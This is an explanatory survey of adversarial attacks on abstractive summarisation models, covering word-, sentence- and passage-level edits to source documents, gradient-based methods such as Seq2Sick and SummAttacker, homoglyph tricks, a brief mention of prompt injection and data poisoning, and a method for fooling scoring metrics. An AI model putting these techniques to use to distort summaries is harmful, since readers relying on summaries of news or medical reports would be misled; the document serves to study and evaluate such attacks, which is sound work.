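# Adversarial changes to source documents in abstractive summarisation: words, sentences and whole passages

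## What does it mean to attack a summariser through its source document?

Abstractive summarisation is the automatic writing of a short text that gives the main content of a longer one in new wording. An extractive summariser instead copies sentences or fragments from the source. Li (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Generative Models*, lists news, legal documents, education and health records among the fields that now use automatic summaries. People often read a summary instead of the source, so anyone who can alter the source can mislead them without touching the summariser. Researchers call this an adversarial attack when the attacker chooses the alteration for its effect on the model's output. An accidental change, such as a typing error, counts as noise, though it might do the same harm.

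### The summariser and its score

Much of the research on such attacks has used three models: BART, T5 and PEGASUS. All three are encoder-decoder models, in which an encoder network turns the source into vectors and a decoder network generates the summary from them, word by word. They were trained in two stages. In the first, the model learns to restore ordinary text that has been deliberately damaged, so no summaries are needed. Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *BART*, blanked out stretches of words and shuffled the sentences. T5's training corrupted random spans of text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *PEGASUS*, removed whole sentences that shared many words with the rest of the document and trained the model to write them, on the theory that this resembles summarising. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on pairs of documents and human summaries. A model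 fine-tuned on BBC articles with one-sentence summaries will then produce one-sentence summaries, and it cannot reliably follow instructions about length or emphasis.

Users can paste a document into a general language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and ask for a summary without fine-tuning the model for the task. *A Systematic Survey of Text Summarization* (Zhang, 2024) divides the field's history at the arrival of these models. According to *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), general models consistently outperform encoder-decoder models on recent benchmarks, although factual consistency is still a problem. Many attack results come from the older encoder-decoder models, so the reported numbers may not carry over to the systems most people now use.

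The following invented news report is short enough to keep in view.

> (1) The council closed Marl Bridge to all traffic on Monday. (2) Inspectors had found cracks in two of its steel beams. (3) The council blames heavy lorries, which have used the bridge since work on the motorway began.
>
> (4) Drivers must meanwhile take the ring road, a detour of nine kilometres. (5) Pedestrians can still cross by the footbridge at the old mill.
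>
> (6) Repairs will cost about £2 million. (7) The county will pay half of that sum, £1 million. (8) The council expects to reopen the bridge in March.

A summariser might reduce this to "Marl Bridge will stay shut until March because of cracked beams; repairs will cost £2 million."

To put a number on the quality of such a summary, researchers usually turn to ROUGE. *ROUGE* (2004), the paper that introduced the score, defines it as a count of the units (single words, longer word sequences, word pairs) that a machine's summary shares with summaries written by people. The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words. Suppose that the human summary is "The bridge reopens in March" and the machine's is "The bridge reopens in August":

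ROUGE-1 recall = shared words ÷ words in the human summary = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8

Recall does not account for the length of the machine's summary, so many papers instead report F1, which averages recall with precision (shared words divided by the words in the machine's summary). Here recall, precision and F1 are all 0.8, a high score for a summary that gives the wrong month. The correct summary "Traffic can cross again in March" shares only "in" and "March" with the human version, so its recall is 0.4. ROUGE measures wording, so a fall in ROUGE after an attack is evidence that the wording changed. Someone has to check separately whether the summary became false.

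### The attack as a constrained problem

Let x be the original source document and x′ the altered one. F is the summariser, so F(x) is the summary of the original and F(x′) the summary of the altered text. The attacker looks for the x′ that will

maximise D(F(x), F(x′))

subject to

S(x, x′) ≤ ε

M(x, x′) ≤ μ

C(x) − C(x′) ≤ κ

D is the distance between two summaries, which could be 1 minus their ROUGE overlap. S is the size of the perturbation, for instance the share of words that differ, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. M is the change in meaning between the two documents, and μ is its limit. C scores a document's coherence, meaning how well its sentences agree with and follow from one another, and κ is the largest loss of coherence the attacker will accept. The last line compares two scores rather than requiring a fixed level because some sources are not very coherent to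 begin with.

No single paper uses exactly this form. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general version, which combines a goal that the attack either meets or misses with a list of constraints that the altered text either passes or fails. Other papers measure how much the text changes. *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation* (Chen, Long and colleagues, 2023) caps the number of changed words, while *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018) sets no cap and applies a penalty that grows with the size of the change.

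D also depends on which summary the new one is compared with. The formula above uses the model's own earlier summary, whereas Chen and colleagues push the output away from a target summary, the one the model ought to produce. The two measures can disagree, since a poor summary can change a lot without getting any worse. A chatbot that picks its words partly at random may also write two different summaries of the same unaltered document, so an experimenter needs to know how far above zero D is without an attack.

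Morris and colleagues sort the constraints on text attacks into four families and illustrate them with the opening of Shakespeare's sonnet 18, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks the constraint on meaning, and "Shall I compares thee" breaks the one on grammar. Adding many misspellings breaks the limit on overlap, or how many characters the two versions share. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the meaning but violates what they call non-suspicion, because a reader would suspect tampering.

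Coherence across sentences is not among the four. This matters little for attacks on single sentences, but it is a real gap for whole documents, because neither meaning nor grammar can substitute for coherence. In the bridge report, changing only "£2 million" to "£3 million" in sentence 6 leaves every sentence grammatical, but the document contradicts itself because the county now pays half of £3 million with £1 million. Changing the second figure to £1.5 million as well restores coherence (C) but moves the meaning (M) further from the original. Moving sentence 7 to the top of the report instead changes no facts, but leaves "that sum" with nothing to refer to.

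Of the three limits, the one on perturbation size is harder to set than it looks, because text has no agreed measure of distance. In an image, an attacker can shift every pixel by an amount too small to see, and standard formulas add up the shifts. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, point out that text has no equivalent formula and that a reader will generally notice even one altered character in a sentence. (Homoglyphs, characters that look alike but have different computer codes, are an exception to the second point.) Michel and colleagues score similarity of meaning in the source and damage to the output separately, which at least prevents a destructive rewrite of the source from being counted as a good attack.

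The limits matter as much as the search for x′, so a success rate reported without them is not very informative. Morris and colleagues studied two attacks that replace words with synonyms, though the targets were text classifiers, not summarisers. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", and the averages were 3.28 for the first attack and 2.70 for the second. When the researchers tightened the first attack's limits to match human judgement of meaning and added a grammar checker, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%.

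### What the attacker is after, and with what powers

Maximising D suits an attacker who just wants a worse summary. This goal is the easiest to score, but probably the least common among real attackers. A trivial change to the summary, such as replacing "the" with "a", can also count as success, which is why Cheng and colleagues required an output that shared no words with the original one.

More plausible attackers target a particular fact. For example, a haulage firm might want the summary of the bridge report to leave out the heavy lorries. *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) studies this goal, which it calls sentence exclusion. In its scenario, someone plants fabricated news in several foreign outlets and alters the text so that a fact-checking service's summaries omit it. The false story keeps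 spreading because no checker debunks it. For this kind of goal, a yes-or-no test replaces D. Thota and Nilizadeh report the percentage of document sets in which the targeted sentences no longer appear in the summary, and use the change in ROUGE as a second measure, for loss of quality.

The firm might also want more than an omission, such as a summary that blames the council's poor maintenance. The attacker then tries to insert a claim or slant an existing one. Cheng and colleagues test a simple form of insertion, in which the summary must contain every chosen keyword. Li imagines, but does not test, a slanting attack that changes "strong growth ahead" to "moderate progress expected" in the summary of a company's earnings report, to mislead trading software that depends on such summaries. Slanting can also happen by accident. Chen and colleagues changed "government" to "party" in a news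 item in which Barack Obama asked voters to support his government's economic policies, and in BART's summary he urged them to support the Republicans' policies. Nobody had intended that result, so a slanted summary does not prove that the attacker meant to slant it.

Which methods an attacker can use depends on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, such as that of Cheng and colleagues, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which indicate how the output would respond to a small change in each input word. A black-box attacker has only the model's inputs and outputs, and usually has to try many altered documents to find one that works. An attacker who has the source but cannot run the summariser must rely on a tendency that most summarisers share. Thota and Nilizadeh, who assume no access to parameters or training data, similarly rely on lead bias, the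 tendency of summarisers to draw mainly on the opening of a source, and so alter the first two or three sentences of the first document.

Attackers also differ in how much of the text they control. When a summariser reads a single source, the author of that source controls all of its input. Many systems now merge several sources into one answer, and an attacker may control only one of them. *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries* (2025) tests this case with a simulated attacker who writes one of several documents and tries to make the model ignore the rest. Part of the attack is prompt injection, which hides commands to the model inside the document and differs from altering what the document tells human readers. Thota and Nilizadeh also assume an adversary who alters a few documents among many, but one of their tests fits this assumption badly. It moves the first document of the set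 to the end, and someone who owns one source does not normally decide the order in which the system reads them. The attacker would need some control over the system's pipeline or over whatever ranks the documents.

Who wrote x also matters. If an attacker alters another person's report, readers can find the original and compare the two. If the attacker wrote the report, no honest version exists outside the formula, so a limit on S protects nobody. Even readers who know about an alteration may not object. Morris and colleagues mention readers of illegally distributed PDFs, who do not mind alterations to the file as long as the content survives.

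All of these attacks alter the input to a model that has already been trained. Data poisoning instead alters the training examples, so that the model later produces faulty summaries even of unaltered documents. Thota and Nilizadeh also test poisoning, by pairing some training documents with summaries that have reversed sentiment or toxic content. Poisoning requires different access and different defences, and is outside the scope of this report.

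### Levels of change, and the trouble with "document-level"

An attacker can alter the bridge report at three levels without misinforming anybody.

| Level | Harmless change to the bridge report | Words replaced | Sentences reworded or in a new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | "Drivers" becomes "Motorists" in sentence 4 | 1 of 84 | 1 of 8 |
| Sentence | Sentence 2 becomes "An inspection had turned up cracks in two of its steel beams" | a few | 1 of 8 |
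| Passage | The paragraph on repairs moves ahead of the paragraph on detours | none | 5 of 8 |

Moving the paragraph, shown in the last row of the table, is the smallest change if we count replaced words, smaller than a single synonym, but by far the largest if we count affected sentences. Both measures are reasonable, so any claim that larger changes do more damage or are easier to spot depends on which measure is used.

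Many papers would call the paragraph move a "document-level" change, but the literature uses that term in at least three ways. It can mean only that the input is long (a whole article instead of a sentence), that the attacker changes a unit such as a section, or that the text must stay coherent from beginning to end. These properties are independent. One misspelt word in a 300-page inquiry report is a tiny change to a long input. The paragraph move is a passage-level change to a very short input. The edit to the repair costs replaces two figures, but must still keep the text coherent across sentences.

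Some summarisers process only part of a long document. When Zhang and colleagues compared settings for a smaller version of PEGASUS, they cut documents to 400 words and gave the encoder at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words). An attacker who rewrote only page ten of a document would not have affected that model's summary.

Li combines different meanings of "document-level" within a few lines. The thesis attributes the difficulty of attacking summarisers to the "document-level nature" of the task, which Li explains as the need to manipulate entire sections of text while keeping the whole document coherent. But the attack Li proposes for document-level summarisers, summarisation attack via paraphrasing, rewords individual sentences, so it is a sentence-level attack on a long input that aims for coherence. Thota and Nilizadeh use "document level" to mean that the unit is a complete document,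 and their attack changes a document's position in a set without changing its words. Although both attacks carry the same label, the success rate of one is little evidence of how well the other works.

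## When does a changed summary show a fault in the model?

A summary should change when the facts in its source change. If an attacker changes the reopening date in the bridge report from March to May, and the summary then gives May, the attack has misled readers without revealing a fault in the model. The model summarised the altered source correctly. But if another attacker replaces "Drivers" with "Motorists" and the summary gives August instead of March, the model is at fault, because nothing in the source accounts for the new month.

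### Four possible outcomes

An edit can preserve or change the meaning of the source, and the meaning of the summary can likewise stay the same or change.

| Meaning of the source | Meaning of the summary | Example from the bridge report | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserved | Preserved | "Drivers" becomes "Motorists"; the summary still gives March | Nowhere |
| Preserved | Changed | "Drivers" becomes "Motorists"; the summary gives August | The model |
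| Changed | Changed | "March" becomes "May"; the summary gives May | The source |
| Changed | Preserved | "March" becomes "May"; the summary still gives March | Usually the model |

Michel and colleagues, who worked on machine translation, count an attack as evidence of a fault only if it preserves the meaning of the source and destroys the meaning of the output. They combine the two requirements in one number:

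success = s + d

Here s is the similarity between the original and the altered source, and d is the share of its quality score that the translation loses. Both run from 0 to 1. A total above 1 means that the attack damaged the output more than the source. On one of the French-to-English models tested, an attack that could substitute any word cut translation quality by 24.7% but left the sources only 73.2% similar, for a total of 0.98. An attack that swapped letters within words cut quality by 21.8% and kept similarity at 87.0%, for a total of 1.09. The letter swaps are therefore better evidence of a fault in the model, although they reduced quality slightly less.

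The sum works less well for summaries than for translations, because a translation has to render the whole source and a summary leaves most of it out. Changing "March" to "May" alters one of the bridge report's 84 words but one of the three facts in its summary, so the total would exceed 1 even though the model had summarised the altered report correctly.

The two rows of the table in which the source changes also leave out some complications. If the month changes to May in the source but to April in the summary, the model has still made an error. If the attacker lengthens the detour from nine kilometres to twelve, a summary that never mentioned the detour can correctly stay the same. And if the attacker raises the total repair cost but not the county's half, the source supports two different totals, so it is unclear what a faithful summary would say.

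A more reliable method is to check every statement in the new summary against both versions of the source. If both versions support a statement, the edit made no difference to it. If only the altered version supports it, the model has reproduced the attacker's change. If only the original supports it, the model has failed to reflect the change. A statement that neither version supports is the model's own error. This check cannot detect omissions, so the experimenter also needs a list of facts that the summary should contain.

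### When the correct response is to pass the change on

In *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the meaning of their sources, so a good summariser should have reproduced the changes. They edited the "impression", the part of a radiology report that gives the radiologist's conclusions, and had language models explain it to patients in plain words.

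The researchers edited 13,801 CT and MRI reports in two ways and sampled 300 for the main experiment. Term substitution replaced medical terms with alternatives that change the meaning, such as "severe" for "mild", using a dictionary of 247 terms checked by a radiologist. It made up to one, four or sixteen substitutions per report. Impression removal deleted the numbered point with the most medical terms, or up to three such points. Six models (Qwen 3, MedGemma, versions 3.1 and 3.3 of Llama, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) summarised the original and edited versions under a detailed and a concise prompt, which gave 18,000 pairs of summaries.

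GPT-5 acted as the judge. It first listed each finding with its location, severity and certainty, and then gave the summary of the edited report four scores:

- factual faithfulness, for keeping the facts that the edit had not touched
- certainty fidelity, for keeping the degree of diagnostic certainty
- sensitivity to changes, for reflecting the edit fully, partly or not at all
- hallucination, for adding findings, descriptions or advice that the reports did not contain

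In one example, the original impression reports mild thickening of the gallbladder wall and no evidence of inflammation. The edited version reports severe thickening and states that inflammation cannot be excluded. The patient's summary reported both changes and got full marks, though anyone who relied on it would be badly misinformed about the scan.

These are the results of the three models with the best faithfulness scores under the detailed prompt:

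| Model | Faithful after substitution | Faithful after removal | Hallucination after substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 94.2% | 28.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.6% | 91.3% | 35.3% |
| MedGemma | 67.0% | 83.2% | 41.9% |

Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 were faithful less than half the time after substitution and hallucinated in more than 60% of summaries. Certainty fidelity was close to factual faithfulness. For GPT-5-mini, certainty fidelity was 84.9% after substitution and 89.3% after removal.

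GPT-5-mini reflected substitutions fully in 39.9% of summaries and partly in another 42.0%, so about 18% did not reflect the edit at all. It missed 8.1% of changes to disease names, but 23.7% of changes to anatomical terms, 22.3% of those to expressions of certainty and 21.2% of those to descriptors such as "substantial". An attacker would therefore get a forged diagnosis into the summary more often than an edit that only makes the diagnosis sound worse.

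Two of the study's cases show why a single score is not enough. In one, the edit changed enlarged lymph nodes from "mild" to "marked", and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the enlarged nodes but not how severe the enlargement was. The judge scored this as faithful but insensitive to the edit. In the other, the edit changed blood clots in both lungs to clots in only one. Llama 3.3 correctly followed the edit by reporting one lung, but added an error of its own by placing the clots in the airways instead of the blood vessels.

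A summariser should reflect changes in its source, but this also lets a forger change the summary by altering the source. The model that dropped "marked" spared the patient a false alarm, but only by accident, and it would presumably have dropped a true "marked" as well. The detailed prompt also told the models to avoid needlessly alarming language, so some severity terms may be missing because of that instruction rather than through error. Across the six models, that prompt made substitutions somewhat less likely to appear in the summary (an odds ratio of 0.84), although the study did not test which instruction was responsible.

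The rates need careful reading because Paschali and colleagues give no scores for summaries of unedited reports. Radiologists and the judge flagged 66 reports for hallucinations. Of the 100 hallucinations in them, 45 were unsupported advice about follow-up, the largest group, and only two were invented diseases. A model that adds advice to an edited report probably adds it to an original one too, so we cannot attribute all of the 28.1% to the attack. GPT-5-mini's 89.8% sensitivity to removal is also less impressive than it looks, because the model saw only the shortened report and just had to avoid inventing the missing finding.

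The judge's ratings are another source of doubt. On 105 summaries, the judge's overall agreement with two radiologists, measured by macro-F1 (where 1 is perfect), was 0.55 and 0.56, and the radiologists' agreement with each other was 0.53. The judge did about as well as a human rater, but two raters answering a yes-or-no question at random, with the same share of yeses, would average about 0.5. For hallucination, the radiologists' agreement with each other was only 0.46. When MedGemma replaced GPT-5 as judge, it ranked its own summaries first for faithfulness.

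### What a fall in ROUGE leaves open

Automatic scores would be a cheap way around such judges if they could sort the four outcomes. ROUGE cannot, because it counts shared words. Suppose that the summary before the attack was "Repairs to the bridge will cost £2 million", and compare three summaries that might follow the attack:

- "Fixing the bridge will cost about £2 million" rewords it.
- "Repairs to the bridge will cost public money" omits the sum.
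- "Repairs to the bridge will cost almost nothing" invents a claim.

Each summary has eight words and shares six with the earlier one, so its ROUGE-1 score is 0.75. If the attacker had changed the source to say that repairs would cost almost nothing, the last summary would be faithful, but its score would still be 0.75.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good summary either. Mu and Lim (2022), in *Universal Evasion Attacks on Summarization Scoring*, built a system that scored well on three popular measures without writing summaries. The measures were ROUGE, METEOR, which also counts synonyms and different forms of a word as matches, and BERTScore, which compares words through vectors that represent their meaning in context. One part of the system predicted which words of a news article a human summary would contain and strung together the longest runs of them, producing broken sentences. The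 other part searched for a string of symbols that BERTScore would rate highly against almost any sentence. BERTScore's underlying model reads at most 512 tokens, so putting a long enough string of symbols before the broken sentences kept the model from reading them.

On a standard set of news articles, this output scored 48.18 on ROUGE-1 (here out of 100), against 46.67 for the best real summariser in the comparison and 44.16 for BART. It came second on METEOR. Its BERTScore of 87.80 was slightly below BART's 88.62, but a single full stop averaged about 89, higher than every summariser. Mu and Lim note that a simple check for strings of symbols would catch their attack. Editing a source document is unlikely to produce such output, but the result shows that a steady score does not prove that a summary has survived an attack.

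More recent work has tested a wider range of measures, with mixed results. For *Information Satisfaction*, Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026) had a language model lengthen and shorten summaries of scientific papers while keeping their content. ROUGE and BERTScore both changed by more than 5%, so an attack that only made summaries longer would look harmful on either measure. The researchers also appended unrelated sentences to summaries and had language models judge them. Llama 3.3 tended to lower its score for coherence but raise its score for informativeness, while the smaller Prometheus model lowered its scores for relevance and fluency. Whether an attack looks successful could therefore depend on which model is the judge.

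Factual-consistency metrics come closer to what is needed because they check a summary against its source. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) altered summaries in seven ways, including paraphrases that had to keep all the information, and found the scores of two such metrics, MiniCheck and UniEval, the most stable overall. But a metric's score must also fall when a fact is wrong. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) tested metrics on factual corrections to faulty summaries and on harmless rewrites by GPT-4. QuestEval scores did not improve meaningfully after the corrections, and MiniCheck and UniEval scores changed sharply when a rewrite used negation to express the same meaning. Before relying on any of these metrics, an experimenter should test it on harmless rewordings and planted errors of the kind that the attack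 produces.

### How often summaries change without an attacker

Even a perfect measure would detect some distorted summaries of unaltered documents. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan et al., 2025) measured how often a summary changes the framing of its source, defined as positive, negative or neutral sentiment. Four models summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews from NPR and CNN. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the sentiment of each source and summary, and a mismatch counted as a change of framing.

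The rate on the reviews was 14.5% for Llama-3-8B, 14.9% for Llama-3.2-3B, 16.0% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 34.5% for Phi-3-mini. On the news interviews, all four models had rates between 21.9% and 26.2%. An attack on Llama-3-8B that changed the framing of 15% of review summaries would therefore have achieved almost nothing.

Most of these changes were to or from neutral. The most common change was from positive to neutral in the reviews and from negative to neutral in the interviews. Complete reversals, from positive to negative or the other way, made up 1.6% to 4.0% of review summaries, depending on the model, and less than 1% of interview summaries. An attack that turns praise into condemnation therefore has a much lower baseline to exceed than one that only weakens the praise, and a paper that reports only "changed sentiment" doesn't separate the two.

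Some of the measured baseline may come from the judge's errors. GPT-4o-mini matched the reviewers' star ratings, grouped as negative, neutral or positive, for 92% of a sample of 500 reviews. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would mismatch even if no summary had changed the framing, which is roughly the rate measured for three of the four models. The errors are probably not independent, since a review that is hard to label will often have a summary that is too, and some of the 8% may be reviews whose star rating does not fit the text. Still, the true rate of framing changes could be well below the measured one. An attack experiment that uses the same judge should compare its result with the measured rate, because the judge's errors affect both. The models are also small or old by the standards of 2026, so these figures cannot replace a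 baseline measured on the model under attack.

### Controls for a fair experiment

A baseline for one model needs more than one summary of each document. Alessa and colleagues used a fixed random seed and settings that made the output nearly deterministic, whereas Paschali and colleagues let the models choose words partly at random but ran each query once. Neither design measures how much the summaries of one document vary between runs. With repeated sampling, the experimenter can subtract that variation. Let F₁ and F₂ be two separate runs of the same summariser and D the distance between two summaries, as before:

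effect of the edit = average D(F₁(x), F₂(x′)) − average D(F₁(x), F₂(x))

Suppose two summaries of the unaltered bridge report differ by 0.30 on average. If a summary of the altered report differs from them by 0.35, the edit accounts for only 0.05 of that difference.

The prompt has to stay the same throughout. Alessa and colleagues tried a prompt that told the models to avoid framing bias and preserve the original sentiment. On the same reviews, it raised the rate of framing changes from 14.9% to 24.0% for Llama-3.2-3B and lowered it from 34.5% to 25.5% for Phi-3-mini.

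Subtracting the variation between runs shows whether the edit had an effect, but a random edit of the same size might have had as much. To test the attacker's method of choosing edits, the comparison must also include random edits that are equally large and obey the same limits on meaning and coherence. For a word-level attack, these could replace randomly chosen words with synonyms. For an attack that moves a paragraph, they could move other paragraphs of similar length. If an attack aims to keep certain sentences out of the summary, the comparison must also include how often summaries of the unaltered documents omit those sentences, since any summary omits most of its source.

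Alessa and colleagues tested a condition close to a random edit, in which they shuffled all the sentences of the source. In this condition, the rate of framing changes rose from 14.5% to 21.2% in Llama-3-8B's review summaries but fell from 34.5% to 28.2% in Phi-3-mini's. They also changed the prompt to tell the model that the text was out of order, so the results do not isolate the effect of sentence order. The results still suggest that a reordering attack on Llama-3-8B should be compared with a baseline nearer 21% than 14.5%.

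Black-box attacks can also appear to succeed by chance, because they try many edits and keep the one with the worst result. Suppose each attempt has an independent 15% chance of changing the framing for reasons unrelated to the edit. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one apparent success is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. Experimenters must therefore give random edits the same number of attempts as the attack, and should run the selected document through the summariser several more times and count only those new summaries.

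## How much can changes to characters and words do?

A word-level attacker first has to find the right words to change. The bridge report has 84 words. If each had ten plausible substitutes, an attacker could make 840 one-word edits and about 350,000 two-word edits, far too many to try one by one. Two attacks on summarisers, Seq2Sick and SummAttacker, use the model's gradients to narrow the search, so both are white-box attacks.

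### Seq2Sick: searching among word vectors

Cheng and colleagues tested Seq2Sick on a recurrent network, which is an older type of model than BART and reads its source one word at a time. They trained it on 380,000 examples from Gigaword, which pairs the opening sentences of news stories with their headlines. For each position in the summary, the network scores every word in its vocabulary and normally picks the one with the highest score.

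The non-overlap version of the attack tries to push every word of the original summary out of its position. It minimises

sum over positions of max(−ε, score of the original word − best score of any other word)

Suppose "shut" scores 7.0 at the fifth position and the next-highest-scoring word, "closed", scores 5.5. The term for that position is then 1.5. If a change to the source brings the term below zero, "closed" replaces "shut". The constant ε is a safety margin. Lowering a term below −ε has no further benefit, so the search concentrates on positions where the original word still scores highest.

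The keyword version tries to make chosen words appear anywhere in the summary. It minimises

sum over keywords of the lowest value, across positions, of max(−ε, best score of any other word − score of the keyword)

Taking the lowest value means that each keyword only has to become the highest-scoring word at the position where it is already closest to doing so. Two keywords might both be closest at the same position, so Cheng and colleagues exclude any position where a keyword already scores highest.

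Both formulas describe the output, but the attacker can edit only the source. The network represents each source word as a vector of several hundred numbers, and the gradient gives a direction in which to shift them. The shifted vector almost never belongs to a real word. Cheng and colleagues tried finishing the search and then picking the real word nearest to each vector. With the keyword attack, this failed on all 100 Gigaword inputs they tested, because the nearest real word could be far from the vector the search had found. Seq2Sick therefore moves each vector back to a real word after every step, which is called projection. It also penalises distance from the nearest word, which steers the search away from regions where words are sparse.

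Projection alone would not keep the number of changes small. Let δᵢ be the shift in the vector of word i. A common penalty in attacks of this kind adds up the squared lengths of the shifts, so a shift of 0.1 costs only 0.01. The search can then shift every word slightly at almost no cost, and most of the source ends up changed. Seq2Sick uses a penalty called the group lasso, which adds up the plain lengths:

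penalty = λ(‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ + … + ‖δₙ‖)

Each step shortens every shift by a fixed amount and sets any shift smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, shifts of 0.1, 0.15 and 1.5 become 0, 0 and 1.3, so only the third word can change.

Cheng and colleagues ran the attack on Gigaword and on two smaller news collections, DUC2003 and DUC2004. The table gives the range across the three. The last column is the number of changed words divided by the average input length.

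| Goal | Success rate | Words changed, on average | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-overlap | 84.2–86.0% | 2.2–2.9 | 7–8% |
| One keyword | 99.6–99.8% | 2.0–2.3 | 6–7% |
| Two keywords | 87.6–96.5% | 5.0–5.6 | 14–16% |
| Three keywords | 37.4–43.0% | 8.9–9.4 | 26–29% |

The inputs averaged only 30 to 36 words, so two or three changed words made up about seven per cent of the text. The same share of a 700-word news article would be about 50 words. The experiment does not show what changing three words would do to such an article, where the model has many other sentences to draw on.

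The non-overlap test is also less strict than its name suggests, because it only compares words at the same position in the two summaries. If the original summary were "Marl Bridge will stay shut until March", then "The Marl Bridge will stay shut until March" would count as a complete success, since the added "The" moves every later word along by one. Two of the three non-overlap examples in the paper share words with the original summary.

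A more serious problem is that the attacks can change what the source means. To check for this, Cheng and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on 500 of the altered texts and found a different sentiment in only 2.2%. That is weak evidence, since changing the bridge's reopening from March to May would not affect the sentiment either. In one of their examples, a report that Slobodan Milošević had ordered army units back to barracks, the attack replaced the verb "ordered" with the name "jean-sebastien". The sentence no longer states what he did, so it has no correct summary to compare with the model's. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text, rose only from 102 to 114 on DUC2003 under the non-overlap attack, but to 352 under the two-keyword attack. If an attack must preserve the source's meaning to reveal a fault, many of these successes do not count.

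The keyword attack put "detectives" and "apprehended" into a source about food shortages in North Korea to get "police arrest" into the summary. Cheng and colleagues observe that the inserted words and the keywords occurred together in the training data. The network had learned this association and reproduced it, although the rest of the sentence was about hunger. They suspected that a transformer, the architecture of BART and today's chatbots, would make better use of the context. When they attacked one, the success rate for a single keyword was 17% lower, and the attack had to alter the source more.

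### SummAttacker: replacing the word that matters most

Chen and colleagues built SummAttacker for transformers, with BART as the main target. It first selects a word to replace, then searches for a substitute. At each step of generating a summary, BART gives every source token an attention weight, which controls how much that token contributes to the next word. SummAttacker selects the word containing the token with the highest weight over all steps. It skips the names of people and places to avoid changing facts.

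BART then predicts ten words that would fit in the same place, and the attack discards antonyms and function words such as "the". To choose among the remaining candidates, it uses the gradient g of the log-probability of the target summary with respect to the original word's vector. Moving the vector along g would make the target summary more likely, so the attack picks the candidate whose vector lies most nearly in the opposite direction. If e(w) is the vector of the original word and e(w′) that of the candidate, it maximises

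cosine(e(w′) − e(w), −g)

The cosine is 1 when the replacement moves the vector directly against the gradient, 0 when the movement is at a right angle to the gradient and −1 when it is in the same direction. This takes little computation because the summariser is not run on each candidate, but it gives only an estimate and ignores how far the vector moves.

In Gigaword, Chen and colleagues let the attack change one word per input. The ROUGE-1 score of SSTIA, the most recent of the four existing summarisers they tested, fell by 4.01 points to 36.55, a drop of about a tenth. In CNN/DailyMail, whose news articles average 700 words, the attack could change 5% of the tokens, or roughly 35 words. There the average of three ROUGE scores for another model, R3F, fell by 7.33 points, about a fifth, even though R3F's training method is meant to make it robust to small changes in its input.

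Chen and colleagues conclude that models for short documents are more vulnerable, since a long document gives the model other places to find the same information. That is plausible, but the comparison does not establish it. They describe one word as 1% of a Gigaword input and give the average input as 70 words, but Cheng and colleagues' sample averaged 30, and the examples Chen and colleagues print are also closer to 30. If the average is 30, one word is about 3% of the input, and the loss per 1% of words changed is 1.2 points in Gigaword and 1.5 in CNN/DailyMail. These figures come from different models and different versions of ROUGE, so they do not prove the opposite either. Changing one word clearly did more damage in a short input, but changing the same share of words may do about as much damage at either length.

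Three doctoral students rated 100 original and 100 altered texts from 1 to 5. The average score for meaning fell from 4.4 to 4.1 in Gigaword and from 4.4 to 4.0 in CNN/DailyMail, and grammar scores fell by similar amounts. The students apparently judged whether each text made sense by itself, since the original texts would have scored 5 if the question had been whether they kept the original meaning. An altered text could therefore score well even if its facts were wrong.

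SummAttacker is likely to introduce wrong facts because it uses a language model to fill a gap with words that fit, and these need not be synonyms. In a report on a fire near the ski resort of Sun Valley, the attack changed "wildfire" to "bonfire". SSTIA's new headline mentioned a bonfire near a Californian ski resort. The headline correctly reflected the altered source in mentioning a bonfire, but the same one-word change also led the model to put the resort in California. Neither version of the source says this, and the resort is in Idaho.

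Changing "government" to "party" in the report on Barack Obama also alters the meaning, since a party's policies are not always its government's. But this difference in meaning does not explain why BART's summary named the "gop" (the Republicans) when Obama was a Democrat. Chen and colleagues found that "party" occurred with "gop" six times as often as "government" did. As in the North Korean example, the model seems to have relied on an association between words that conflicted with the meaning of the sentence.

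They also examined 50 cases in which the summary had got worse, and found that the substitutes were on average four times rarer than the words they replaced. From this they infer that the model understands rare words poorly. The inference needs a comparison that the analysis lacks. Words that fit a gap may often be rarer than the original, in which case the substitutes in harmless cases would be rarer too. In a further 20 cases, they compared BART's internal state before and after the attack. The average distance between the two grew from 1.8 in the decoder's first layer to 2.5 in its last, so the disturbance increased on its way through the network. (They went on to train a more resistant summariser on altered documents.)

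### Misspellings and homoglyphs

Character-level attacks exploit the tokeniser, a program that cuts text into pieces from a fixed list before the language model processes it. The model receives a number for each piece instead of the letters themselves. Common words usually have a piece of their own, while rarer words are cut into several. "Bridge" is probably a single piece. If someone replaces the final "e" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same but has a different computer code, the word no longer matches the entry for "Bridge". The tokeniser might return "Br", "idg" and a separate piece for the Cyrillic letter, or, if its list contains no Cyrillic, it might replace that letter with a marker for an unknown character. The reader still sees "Bridge", but the model receives a sequence that was rare or absent in its training data and has to infer the word from context.

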